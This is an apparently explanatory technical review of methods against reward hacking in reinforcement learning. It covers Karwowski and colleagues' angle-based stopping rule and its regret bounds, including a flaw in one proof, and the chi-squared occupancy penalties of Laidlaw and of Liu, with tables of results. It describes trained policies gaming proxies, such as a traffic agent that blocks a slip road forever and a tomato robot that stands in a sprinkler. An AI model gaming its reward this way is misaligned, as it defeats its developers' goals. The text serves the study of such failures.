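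Any local maximum over the polytope is a global one, because each candidate's score is linear in the occupancy measure and the minimum of linear functions is concave. (The printed proof has "convex" instead of "concave".) With a linear reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but with the penalty the best policy may have to mix actions. In the four-article app with θ = 20 degrees, the best policy shows the most-clicked article about 89% of the time and the next one about 11%. Its smallest gain across the candidates is 23.83, compared with 22.96 at the stopping point and 23.78 after full training.

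The improvement is small here, and the guarantee for individual candidates is weaker. Some score lower under this policy than at the stopping point, because raising the lowest score can mean lowering others. Early stopping is also easier to adjust. A developer can train once, save the policies during training and apply the test later for several values of θ, whereas Proposition 4 needs a new optimization each time θ changes. Karwowski and colleagues tested only the stopping rule in their experiments.

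The penalty is also awkward for ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up a reward at each step, because the length q depends on all the agent's visits together and isn't a sum of separate amounts for each step. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar problem, in which the true reward may be any vector within a distance α of the proxy. It proves that the worst-case return is the proxy return minus α‖η‖, if distance and length are both Euclidean. This penalizes the whole occupancy vector instead of only its perpendicular part, because the candidate rewards can differ from the proxy in length as well as direction.

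Gadot and colleagues also showed that the usual method, which computes each state's value from the values of the states that follow it, can produce a policy that is far too cautious, especially when there are many states. The error limit α applies to all states together, but this method in effect allows the worst error in every state separately.

Their solution calculates the worst reward for the current policy, uses it to improve the policy a little, and repeats. The worst reward for each action is R1(s, a) − αη(s, a)/‖η‖, so the reward falls most for the actions that the policy takes most often. The same approach would work for Proposition 4, with κ in place of α and the perpendicular part of the projected occupancy measure in place of η.

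### What must developers approximate in a large environment?

The stopping rule uses the proxy gain between two policies, the distance between their occupancy measures, the length of the projected proxy, and the assumed angle θ. Proposition 4 uses the perpendicular part of the occupancy measure instead of the distance. Only θ depends on the true reward, but the other quantities can also be hard to compute when there are many states.

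For a small process, a computer can find the occupancy measure exactly by solving a set of linear equations:

η = (I − γΠT)⁻¹Πμ.

Here I is the identity matrix, T contains the transition probabilities, and Π spreads the visits to each state over the actions that the policy takes there. Karwowski and colleagues leave out the discount factor γ, but Gadot and colleagues include it in the corresponding formula. For larger processes, Karwowski and colleagues suggest either approximating this solution or running the policy many times and counting its visits. They warn that counting visits may take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates.

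Noise in the counts also biases the test toward stopping too soon. Random errors in two independent estimates make the occupancy measures look further apart, on average, than they are, so the proxy reward gained per unit of distance looks too small. The bias is worst late in training, when successive policies differ only slightly, and in environments so large that two runs almost never visit the same state.

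The direction of steepest ascent is also hard to find. Karwowski and colleagues say that projecting exactly onto the polytope is infeasible because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. That number need not be an obstacle in itself, since the polytope can also be described with one equation per state and one inequality per state and action. But this description requires the transition probabilities, and it becomes unmanageable if there are too many states to list. In their experiments, Karwowski and colleagues instead approximated steepest ascent with the two training methods from their earlier tests, maximal causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality.

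*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) uses a different distance, which can be estimated without listing all the states. Its method maximizes the proxy return minus a penalty based on the χ² divergence between the occupancy measures of the trained policy and a reference policy. This divergence depends on the ratio of the two occupancy measures at each state and action. A neural network called a discriminator is trained to tell which of the two policies produced a given state and action, and its output approximates the logarithm of the ratio.

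They tested this approach on a simulator in which the policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes. The true reward measures the patients' health, while the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. All scores here are true rewards, in thousands. The reference policy scored −72.6, and training on the proxy without a penalty reduced this to −599.0. A χ² penalty on changes in the action probabilities gave −74.8, slightly worse than the reference policy, but a χ² penalty on changes in the occupancy measure gave −47.6. Training on the true reward reached −43.4. Small changes to each dose barely affect the action probabilities, but they can add up to a large change in a patient's glucose level, which appears in the occupancy measure. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, chosen using the true reward, so they show what the penalty can achieve when it is already well tuned.

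Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, bring this approach closer to Proposition 4. They consider every true reward that has a correlation r with the proxy over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Normalize the proxy to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let E be its average under the trained policy. For true rewards normalized in the same way, the worst-case return is

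rE − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E²).

This is the expression p cos θ − q sin θ with a different measure of length. The correlation r replaces cos θ, so √(1 − r²) replaces sin θ. The χ² divergence is the squared length of the change from the reference policy when each state and action is weighted by how often the reference policy visits it. E is the part of that change along the proxy, so by Pythagoras' theorem the perpendicular part is √(χ² − E²). The reference policy scores zero, so if this expression is positive and the assumed correlation is right, the trained policy is better than the reference policy under the true reward.

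The accuracy of this calculation depends on the discriminator. Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw and colleagues' original method updated the discriminator too few times per round of training, and that the resulting policies still reached some states that the reference policy never visits. In those states the correlation gives no information about the true reward, which could be arbitrarily low. More updates greatly reduced these visits. Liu and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the average error in the estimated ratio. The limit is the sum of a fixed term and a term that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the second term takes 16 times as many samples. The actual error may shrink faster.

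Their method had better worst-case returns than that of Laidlaw and colleagues in tests that included traffic control, a pandemic simulator and a language model. This is partly to be expected, since their method optimizes worst-case return. They had to choose r by trying several values, and settled on values from 0.3 to 0.9, which correspond to angles from about 73 to 26 degrees.

A developer doesn't need a discriminator for a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt. Each answer can count as one action, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that the divergence between occupancy measures then equals the divergence between the distributions of answers. The developer can calculate the required ratio for any sampled answer from the probabilities that the two models assign to its tokens. This shortcut fails once the model uses tools or holds a longer conversation, because its earlier actions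 then affect which states it reaches.

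## What does the guarantee promise, and what does stopping early cost?

If the bound θ on the angle is right, the stopping rule ensures that true reward never falls before training stops. But a policy that has never got worse may still be poor, so Karwowski and colleagues also bound its regret. Their Proposition 5 assumes that both rewards have length 1 and that the angle between them is θ. After n steps of steepest ascent,

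J_R0(π*) − J_R0(π_n) ≤ diameter(Ω) − ‖η^{π_n} − η^{π_0}‖ cos θ.

Here π* is the best policy for the true reward, Ω is the polytope of occupancy measures, and its diameter is the greatest distance between any two of its points. Because the reward vector has length 1, moving between two points of Ω changes the true reward by at most the distance between them, so no two policies differ in true reward by more than the diameter. The proof then subtracts the true reward already gained in training, which it treats as the straight-line distance from the start times cos θ.

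The guarantee limits regret, which is the gap in true reward between the stopped policy and the best possible policy. Karwowski and colleagues introduce it as a limit on the true reward lost by stopping early, but regret can be larger than that loss because training on the proxy may never reach the best policy. In the three-article news app, learning peaks at 25 during training on clicks, while an app that showed only in-depth articles would score 45. Regret at the peak is therefore 20, even though further training would not increase learning.

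### How loose is the bound?

The diameter is hard to compute for a large process, so Karwowski and colleagues suggest replacing it with 2/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. They call this replacement crude. It equals 200 when γ is 0.99.

Suppose the process has 256 combinations of state and action, and the true reward is +1/16 for some of them and −1/16 for the rest, so the reward vector has length 1. The entries of an occupancy measure add up to 100, so every policy's return is between −6.25 and 6.25, and regret can't exceed 12.5. The distance travelled is at most about 141, so the bound is at least 59 however far training goes. That is more than the largest possible regret, so the bound guarantees nothing in this process.

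Some of the slack is easy to remove. Occupancy measures have no negative entries, so the diameter is at most √2/(1 − γ), or 141 in this case. Replacing the diameter with the greatest distance from the starting policy to any other policy tightens the bound further, since the proof only requires a limit on how much true reward could be gained from the start. This distance is at most √(1/(1 − γ)² + ‖η^{π_0}‖²), which is just over 100 if the starting policy spreads its visits evenly over the 256 combinations. The resulting bound is still far above 12.5 unless training has moved the policy a long way.

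Other regret bounds for imperfect rewards are loose too. In the discussion of Karwowski and colleagues' forum post, a researcher cites a bound they call "horrible". It limits the regret of a policy that is optimal for the proxy to 2/(1 − γ) times the largest difference between the proxy and true rewards in any state. If γ is 0.99 and the rewards differ by at most 0.1, the bound is 20.

### A gap in the proof

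The proof assumes that the true reward increases by cos θ per unit of distance. This is correct while steepest ascent runs parallel to the projected proxy, but after the first turn the path can be at a larger angle to the true reward than the proxy is. The ICLR 2024 version by Karwowski and colleagues repeats the preprint's proposition and proof, and neither version mentions this problem.

The three-move example shows the size of the error. With θ at 30 degrees, training stops after two moves of length 1, at 0 and 40 degrees to the proxy. The straight-line distance from the start is 1.88, so the gain according to the proof is 1.88 × cos 30° = 1.63. But if the true reward is tilted 30 degrees from the proxy, away from the turn, the actual gain is only 1.21.

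The proposition itself can also fail, because it covers every policy on the path, not just the one where the rule stops. The table shows the proposition applied to the news app, where clicks and learning are 60 degrees apart. All figures are in units of learning, so the bounds are multiplied by learning's projected length, √14.

| Point on the path | Actual regret | Proposition 5 | Corrected bound | Corrected bound, using distance from the start |
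|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 27 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 27.5 |
| No notices left | 20 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 20.5 |
| Sensational only | 36 | 33.9 | 56.6 | 36.5 |

After full training, the regret of 36 exceeds the proposition's bound of 33.9. The bound keeps improving as the policy moves further from the start, even while learning falls from 25 to 9.

The corrected bound credits each move separately. If move i has length ℓ_i and is at an angle ψ_i to the projected proxy, the angle between that move and the true reward is at most ψ_i + θ. So, for a true reward of projected length 1,

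J_R0(π*) − J_R0(π_n) ≤ diameter(Ω) − Σ_i ℓ_i cos(ψ_i + θ).

In the three-move example, the sum after two moves is cos 30° + cos 70° = 1.21, which matches the less favourable true reward. The last column of the table also replaces the diameter with the greatest distance from the starting policy. Its values are within 0.5 of the actual regret, partly because learning happens to point almost directly from the random policy towards the best one.

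The same reasoning works for the straight line from the start to the final policy. If that line has length D and makes an angle Ψ with the projected proxy, the true reward has gained at least D cos(Ψ + θ). This bound is never less than the sum of the bounds for the separate moves, since a single true reward can't be the worst case for every move unless the path always turns the same way. Liu and colleagues calculate a worst-case return of the same form from a correlation. They prove that the true reward gained over the reference policy is at least this large, provided that the trained policy takes only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes in the same state.

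Proposition 5 also has a smaller problem, which affects even the first stretch of the path. It scales the rewards to length 1 before projecting them, but projection can shorten them. Learning has length 5.10 before projection and 3.74 afterwards, so the proposition would give a gain of 9.5 on the first stretch, when learning actually rises by 7. The corrected bound and the table avoid this error by scaling the true reward so that its projected length is 1.

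### What did stopping cost in the experiments?

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on the same small processes in which they had measured how often true reward falls. They had constructed both rewards in each process, so they could calculate the angle between them exactly. The rule eliminated the drop in every case. Theorem 1 guarantees this when θ is right, so the result mainly confirms that the calculations worked, except at 320 of the 30,400 data points, where numerical errors prevented the program from producing an answer.

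The experiment was more informative about the loss from stopping early, which the table measures as the true reward given up by stopping instead of training fully. The averages cover both ways of varying optimization pressure, and the other columns are for maximal causal entropy. "Path" grids are grid worlds in which one random route between two corners has no penalty and the cells off it do.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Middle half of runs | Largest gain from stopping |
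|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grids | 44% | 44% | 13% to 72% | 14% |
| Path grids | 41% | 36% | 8% to 70% | 62% |
| Other grids | 30% | 21% | 4% to 46% | 21% |
| Binary trees | 21% | 10% | 0.1% to 36% | 49% |
| Random processes | 10% | 0.1% | 0% to 15% | 43% |

The rule lost an average of about 26% of the reward over all the runs, more than Karwowski and colleagues had expected. As they had expected, the choice of training method made little difference, with the median losses for the two methods within about two percentage points of each other in every environment. Losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

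Losses varied widely around the averages. In half of the random processes, stopping early lost almost nothing, either because the rule let training run nearly to the end or because the rest of training barely changed the true reward. But every type of environment also had runs that lost at least 99.8%. The rule was given the exact angle in these runs, and a developer who has to add a safety margin would stop at the same point or earlier.

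Stopping sometimes gained true reward, which appears in the published figures as a negative loss. The loss combines two amounts:

loss = (true reward at the peak − true reward at the stopping point) − drop.

The part in brackets is what the rule forgoes by stopping before the peak, and the drop is the fall it avoids. In about 81% of the original data points there was no drop, so stopping could only lose true reward or leave it unchanged. Among the runs with a drop, Karwowski and colleagues fitted the line

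loss = 0.388 − 1.863 × drop.

On this line, stopping early neither helps nor hurts when the drop is about 0.21, or about a fifth of the range between the worst policy and the best. Most drops were smaller than that. But the line explains only 23% of the variation, so the size of the drop alone doesn't determine whether stopping early helps.

In the news app, stopping early yields 25 whether the true reward is learning or advertising, while full training yields 9 for learning and 45 for advertising, so stopping helps in the first case and hurts in the second. If a developer thinks the two are equally likely, the expected reward is 25 from stopping and 27 from full training. Stopping therefore has a slightly lower average but a much better worst case (25 instead of 9). Karwowski and colleagues recommend their method when avoiding Goodharting is essential, and accept that it can yield less true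 reward than ordinary training.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more broadly that early stopping, KL penalties and reward clipping all hold back real progress as well as hacking, because they can't distinguish between the two. Karwowski and colleagues' rule has this limitation, since you can't tell learning from advertising by the clicks alone.

Stopping early can still help when training would otherwise go badly wrong. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports a test on the language model Llama2-7B in which a detector of reward hacking determined when to stop. GPT-4 judged the answers to two sets of prompts, and early stopping did substantially better than standard training and also better than training with a KL penalty, which restricts the policy from the beginning. That stopping rule relies on signs of hacking, not an assumed angle,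 so its success doesn't show how the angle rule would perform on a language model.

### What if the assumed angle is wrong?

If θ is larger than the real angle, the set of candidates still includes the true reward, so the true reward never falls before training stops. The only loss is any true reward the developer would have gained by stopping later. In the three-move example, assuming 60 degrees instead of the real 30 reduces the gain in true reward to 0.87, from 1.21 or 1.85 depending on which way the true reward is tilted.

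If θ is smaller than the real angle, the true reward may not be among the candidates, and then the guarantee no longer applies. Karwowski and colleagues warn that the result can then be as bad as with no stopping rule. This happens in the news app if the developers assume 10 degrees when the real angle is 60. The threshold is sin 10° × 3.74 = 0.65 clicks per unit of distance, and the second stretch gains 0.71, so training continues until the app shows only sensational articles. Learning falls to 9, as it would have without the rule.

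An underestimate doesn't always do harm. Any assumption above about 11 degrees still stops this app's training at the right place.

The geometry also limits how fast the true reward can fall. Suppose the real angle exceeds θ by δ. Every step that the rule allows is at most 90° − θ from the proxy, so it is at most 90° + δ from the true reward. The true reward can therefore fall by at most

sin δ · ‖M_τR0‖

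per unit of distance. An underestimate of 5 degrees allows a fall at 9% of the fastest possible rate, and one of 50 degrees allows 77%. For the app's second stretch, which has length √32, an underestimate of 50 degrees allows learning to fall by up to 16.2, and it actually falls by 16.

A small underestimate can still do a lot of damage if training continues a long way. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that the process's transition probabilities, which determine the shape of the polytope, might also limit the total damage, but they leave this for future work.

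### Does the rule stop too early to be useful?

One reader of Karwowski and colleagues' forum post guessed that the rule would "stop so early as to be useless". In the reader's example, an agent playing the video game Mario earns a point for each unit it moves right and loses one for each unit it moves left. Suppose one candidate for the true reward gives a point whenever Mario falls into a pit. An agent that presses buttons at random stays near the start and rarely reaches the pit. A little training makes it move right and fall in more often, so both rewards rise. With more training, it learns to jump over the pit, and the pit reward falls. Protecting every reward that early training improves would therefore mean stopping training before the agent learned to clear the first obstacle.

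Another commenter replied that the objection is at least partly right in spirit, but that the rule only has to protect rewards within θ of the proxy, and a small enough θ excludes strongly opposed rewards such as the one for falling into pits. The commenter added that the objection seems to describe gradual changes to the policy, whereas the rule uses directions in the space of occupancy measures. A small change in which buttons the agent presses may at first affect only whether it reaches the pit. But a direction in occupancy space already reflects the parts of the level beyond the pit, so the first stretch of steepest ascent may include learning to jump.

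The reply only partly answers the objection, because a small angle still allows mixtures of the proxy and the pit reward. Suppose the pit reward is perpendicular to the proxy and has the same projected length. Then the proxy plus w times the pit reward is within θ of the proxy if w is at most tan θ, which is 0.18 for 10 degrees and 0.58 for 30 degrees. The rule must therefore allow for a true reward that gives most of its weight to moving right but some to falling.

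How early the rule stops depends heavily on θ. For example, a news app has 100 kinds of article, which get 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 clicks. It starts by choosing at random, averaging 50.5 clicks per article, and steepest ascent then drops the least-clicked kinds one at a time. The last two columns show the change in true reward per article since the start, under the worst candidate with the same projected length as clicks.

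| Assumed θ | Kinds still shown when training stops | Average clicks when training stops | Worst change in true reward when training stops | Worst change after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 31 | 90.0 | +33.1 | −0.4 |
| 30° | 62 | 79.7 | +20.4 | −98.6 |
| 60° | 90 | 70.3 | +9.0 | −220.3 |

With θ at 30 degrees, the rule stops early, while the app still shows 62 kinds of article. By then, training has achieved 59% of the possible increase in clicks, and every candidate for the true reward has risen by at least 20.4. Full training would show only the most-clicked article. A true reward within 30 degrees of clicks can closely match them on almost every article and still be very low for that one, so the worst case is much lower under full training.

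At 10 degrees, the rule keeps 80% of the possible increase in clicks, so it is still useful if the proxy is that good and the developer knows it. The commenter who defended the rule called finding a bound on the angle a "pretty big question" and did not yet think highly of any existing idea for doing so.

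## Is the angle the right measure of how wrong a proxy is?

The stopping rule describes a proxy's error with a single angle. In the discussion of Karwowski and colleagues' forum post, John Wentworth objects that this is the wrong kind of error to measure. He sees Goodhart's law as a problem of generalization rather than approximation. On his view, a proxy can be slightly inaccurate everywhere and do little harm, but it does damage when it works well for familiar behaviour and then fails for the new behaviour that optimization produces.

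The argument starts from a simple fact. Suppose the proxy value U′ of every outcome is within ε of its true value U. Let x* be the outcome with the highest true value and x′ the one with the highest proxy value. Then

U(x′) ≥ U′(x′) − ε ≥ U′(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε.

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no outcome has a higher proxy value than x′. Maximizing the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε of true value. The worst case is when the proxy value is ε too low for the best outcome and ε too high for the chosen one.

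In reinforcement learning, ε has to bound the error in the total return. If ε bounds only the error at each step, the same argument gives the "horrible" regret bound mentioned earlier, because small errors can add up to a large one.

Wentworth's examples of real failures look different. When the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people began farming snakes. When Soviet planners rewarded nail factories for the number of nails they made, the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. In both cases the proxy was reasonable for the behaviour its designers had in mind, but it became worthless once people changed their behaviour to earn the reward.

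The angle is less demanding than Wentworth's ε, however, because it averages errors instead of limiting the largest one. Suppose there are 10,000 possible outcomes, half with a true value of 1 and half with −1. The proxy is right about all of them except one bad outcome, which it values at 10. The two rewards are only about 6 degrees apart, yet full optimization picks the bad outcome. A small angle therefore allows a proxy to be badly wrong in a small part of the space, and the stopping rule is meant to end training before that matters. But a small angle rules out a proxy that is badly wrong across most of the space. The proxies that led to snake farms and tiny nails are probably closer to that case, since familiar behaviour is a small part of everything people could do.

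### What equal weights measure

One of the paper's authors replied to Wentworth in the thread that the angle gives every state and action the same weight, as if sampled uniformly. Two rewards at a small angle must therefore agree about most behaviour, including behaviour nobody has seen yet. In that sense, assuming a small angle already assumes generalization.

The same author conceded that uniform weights are probably far from any distribution of behaviour that occurs in practice. Two rewards can look close while people hunt wild snakes and still be far apart by this measure, and the author thinks many cases of Goodharting are of this kind. The results are therefore mainly useful for designing training methods that can estimate the distance between the rewards during training, though the author added that many of the quantities involved are hard to approximate.

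This reply defends the theorem but makes it harder to use, because developers mostly see how a proxy performs on familiar behaviour, and good performance there does not bound the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

Another commenter pointed out that equal weights can also make a proxy look too good, because two rewards could agree on a vast number of improbable states and disagree on the few likely ones. For example, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Suppose both rewards give gibberish a score of 0 and sensible answers a score of about 5, give or take 1. The angle between the rewards is then about 16 degrees, even if their rankings of the sensible answers are completely unrelated. If the proxy instead gives gibberish erratic scores, the angle may be near 90 degrees no matter how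 well the proxy ranks the sensible answers. The angle doesn't measure the proxy's accuracy on the model's likely answers in either case.

One commenter thought that reinforcement learning on language models is unlike direct ascent through the polytope, and concluded that the geometry alone can't show that this mechanism causes Goodharting in the settings people care about. The commenter also warned against reading too much into how common large angles are among random rewards, calling the random choice of rewards "an extremely dubious assumption". This was probably Alex Turner, since the comment mentions proving the "power-seeking theorems" during a PhD.

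### An example with three answers

An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. A chatbot has three possible answers to a question.

| Answer | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy correctly rates A above B, and these two make up 98% of the reference policy's answers. But it wrongly rates C, the worst answer, slightly above A. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward, weighted by how often the policy gives each answer, is 0.88.

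With equal weights, the agreement disappears. After subtracting the plain average from each reward, the true reward is proportional to (8, −1, −7) and the proxy to (2, −5, 3). Their dot product is 16 + 5 − 21 = 0, so the projected angle is 90 degrees.

The angle rule is useless at 90 degrees. Its threshold, sin 90° times the length of the projected proxy, equals the largest gain that any step could make. Only a step exactly along the projected proxy passes the test, so training that departs from that direction fails immediately. A step that does pass leaves the true reward unchanged. If the chatbot followed this direction from the reference policy, it would replace B with a mixture of A and C until it gave A 69% of the time and C 31%, and its true reward would stay at 0.743.

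Yet the proxy is useful here. Training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its score, so a rare answer stays rare for a long time. As the penalty weakens, the true reward rises from 0.743 to a peak of about 0.862, when C accounts for only 7% of the answers. It then falls towards 0.4 as C becomes the most common answer. By contrast, steepest ascent through the polytope adds the same amount of probability to a rare answer as to a common one with the same score. This is an example of the mismatch that Turner's comment describes.

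### Correlation under the reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* replaces the angle with the correlation r between the two rewards over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue that this matches how designers choose proxies, which is to imagine typical behaviour and pick a reward that tracks their goal there. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. The definition doesn't limit the error in states that the reference policy never visits, so the proxy may fail there as badly as in Wentworth's examples. The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below that of the reference policy.

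Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the true reward of the trained policy. Standardize both rewards by subtracting their average under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviation there. Call the results z₀ for the true reward and z₁ for the proxy. Let w(s, a) be the share of time that the reference policy spends on each state and action, with later steps discounted, and let v(s, a) be the same for the trained policy. The χ² divergence between them is

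χ² = Σ (v − w)² / w.

The proof has three steps.

1. Write the standardized proxy as z₁ = r z₀ + e, where e is the part that the true reward does not explain. Under the reference policy, e has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r².
2. The average of e under the trained policy is Σ (v − w)e. Write each term as (v − w)/√w times √w · e. A dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so this average is at most √χ² · √(1 − r²).
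3. Let E be the average of z₁ under the trained policy, which is the standardized proxy gain. The standardized true gain is E minus the average of e, all divided by r.

Therefore

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [E − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The proof divides by w, so the bound applies only if the trained policy never does anything that the reference policy never does.

The bound gives a stopping rule, which is to stop training when the bound peaks. Both E and √χ² usually grow during training. The bound rises as long as each extra unit of √χ² brings more than √(1 − r²) units of proxy gain, and it peaks when the rate falls to that value. If we write r as cos θ, then √(1 − r²) is sin θ. The largest possible gain per unit is 1, so this is the same threshold as in the angle theorem, a fraction sin θ of the most that any change could gain. The difference from the angle theorem is in the weights, because a change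 in a rare answer counts as a longer move here than an equal change in a common one. In the news app with three kinds of article, the starting policy shows each kind equally often, so the weights are equal and the two measures coincide. The correlation between clicks and learning is 0.5, which is the cosine of their 60-degree angle.

For the chatbot, r is 0.878, so the threshold is 0.478. The table shows the path of steepest ascent in the new measure of distance. The last column gives the lower bound in the original units.

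| Policy | Share of A, B and C | Proxy reward | True reward | √χ² | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 | 0.743 |
| B has disappeared | 95.5%, 0%, 4.5% | 0.621 | 0.878 | 0.98 | 0.834 |
| Part of the way to C | 80%, 0%, 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 | 1.52 | 0.796 |
| Only C | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 7.00 | 0.370 |

On the first stretch, the chatbot gains proxy reward at the maximum rate, one standard deviation per unit of distance. Once B has disappeared, it can gain more only by replacing A with C, which adds just 0.04 per unit of distance. A sine rule that measures each step with the new weights therefore stops where B disappears, which is also where the true reward peaks on this path.

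The lower bound peaks slightly later, when C has reached 5.0% and the true reward has fallen to 0.875. This happens because √χ² measures the straight-line distance from the reference policy rather than the length of the path. Just after the turn, the path is almost perpendicular to the line from the reference policy, so √χ² hardly grows. On a path that bends, the bound can peak after the point where the sine rule would stop, but never before it.

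Where B disappears, the bound guarantees 0.834 and the policy achieves 0.878. The worst-case formula of Liu and colleagues guarantees exactly 0.878 there, because it includes only the part of the change perpendicular to the proxy. Both formulas guarantee that a policy beats the reference policy exactly when E is more than √(1 − r²) times √χ².

If we know the reference policy's regret, the theorem also guarantees that the trained policy's regret is at most that amount minus the guaranteed gain. The best possible chatbot always gives answer A and scores 0.9, so the reference policy's regret is 0.157. At the point where answer B disappears, the theorem's upper limit on regret is 0.066, and the actual regret is 0.022.

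### How much optimization does the bound allow?

The factor 1/r in front of the bound seems to suggest that a worse proxy gives a better guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues deny this, but their main text says that the bound decreases as r grows, which is the wrong way round. Their own lemma shows that the guaranteed gain is at most

√χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²)) / r,

and this limit rises with r. It is 0.15 standard deviations per unit of √χ² for a correlation of 0.3, 0.27 for 0.5 and 0.59 for 0.88. In fact, for any given policy the bound itself increases with r, because the proxy gain can never exceed √χ².

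If no two answers have the same proxy score, the χ² divergence for best-of-n is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Suppose the proxy scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution and their correlation with the true reward is 0.88. The bound is then highest at n = 8, where it guarantees a gain of 0.64 standard deviations at a KL divergence of only about 1.2 nats. By n = 50 the bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees that best-of-n is better than drawing one answer.

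Most proxies would allow much more optimization than this. If the errors were normally distributed too, the true reward would keep rising with n, and would already be up by 1.25 standard deviations at n = 8. The bound is much lower because it allows for all of the error to fall on the highest-scoring answers. That is pessimistic, but the chatbot's proxy does fail this way, by overrating an answer that is too rare to affect the correlation much.

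The χ² divergence grows quickly when a policy often does something that was rare under the reference policy. A chatbot that always gives answer C has a √χ² of 7 if C originally had a probability of one in 50. If that probability had been one in a million, √χ² would be about 1,000. This rapid growth protects against strange behaviour that a proxy overrates, but it also prevents the bound from certifying a policy that has learned something new and useful. The method therefore suits a reference policy that already behaves well some of the time and needs to do so more often.

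### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in the insulin simulator and four other environments. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on the proxy alone produced a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

- In the traffic simulator, the policy controls some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short journey times. The trained policy stopped a car on the slip road forever, so the motorway traffic never had to let anyone in.
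- In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out some of the political costs.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered.
- In the RLHF test, a reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy for one with 8 billion, and the policy had 1.4 billion.

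The table gives the median true reward of five runs at the best penalty strength, for the better of two χ² penalties on occupancy measures. One of the two penalties counts only the states visited.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | χ² penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
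| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as for actions | not run |

The penalty on occupancy prevented the collapse everywhere, but the improvement over the reference policy varied. In traffic, the penalty achieved 84% of the gain from training on the true reward, and in the pandemic only 16%. The tomato policy did better than the one trained on the true reward, which suggests that direct training had not found the best policy. Its reference policy was also easy to improve, because the researchers had trained it on the true reward and then made it act at random 10% of the time.

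Penalizing changes in actions worked less well in every simulator, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement. Their proof uses an agent that starts in a good state and at each step has a small chance of moving to a bad one. If the discount factor is 0.99, the reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1% at each step. Raising that probability to 2% barely changes the action probabilities, but it cuts the discounted time in the good state by a third.

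For the language model, whose answers each count as one action, χ² and the usual KL penalty were close at their best settings, at 16.94 and 16.81. But χ² was much easier to tune. It beat the reference policy at five of the nine strengths tested, covering a hundredfold range, while the KL penalty did so at two. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers with those of the reference policy, the χ² models won between 52% and 54% of the comparisons in every run. The median for KL was 51.5%, and one run fell to 12%. These improvements are small, and the main benefit of χ² was reliability.

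The experiments support the type of penalty more than the formula for its strength. Under the theorem, the strength should be √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, where r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. The best strength in all four simulators was 0.2 standard deviations, which matches the formula only if r is about 0.98. If the correlations were lower than that, the penalty that worked best was weaker than the guarantee requires.

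A strong penalty wasn't always safe either. At a full standard deviation, the penalty is at least as large as any possible proxy gain, so no policy can beat the reference policy on the penalized objective. Yet training with this penalty in the insulin simulator gave a true reward of −113.3 thousand, against −72.6 thousand for the reference policy. Errors in estimating the divergence could explain this, since Liu and colleagues found that the method updated its discriminator too rarely.

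### Errors on answers that are already common

Limiting distance helps when the proxy's errors are on rare answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows what happens when they are not, using a model with five possible answers and two proxies.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Proxy that overrates rare answers | Proxy that overrates a common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
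| b | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The reference policy has a true reward of 0.3085. If the proxy overrates the rare answers d and e, optimizing it first raises the true reward, to 0.680 with best-of-n and 0.666 with KL-penalized training. The true reward then falls as the rare answers replace the others. A good stopping rule could more than double the true reward.

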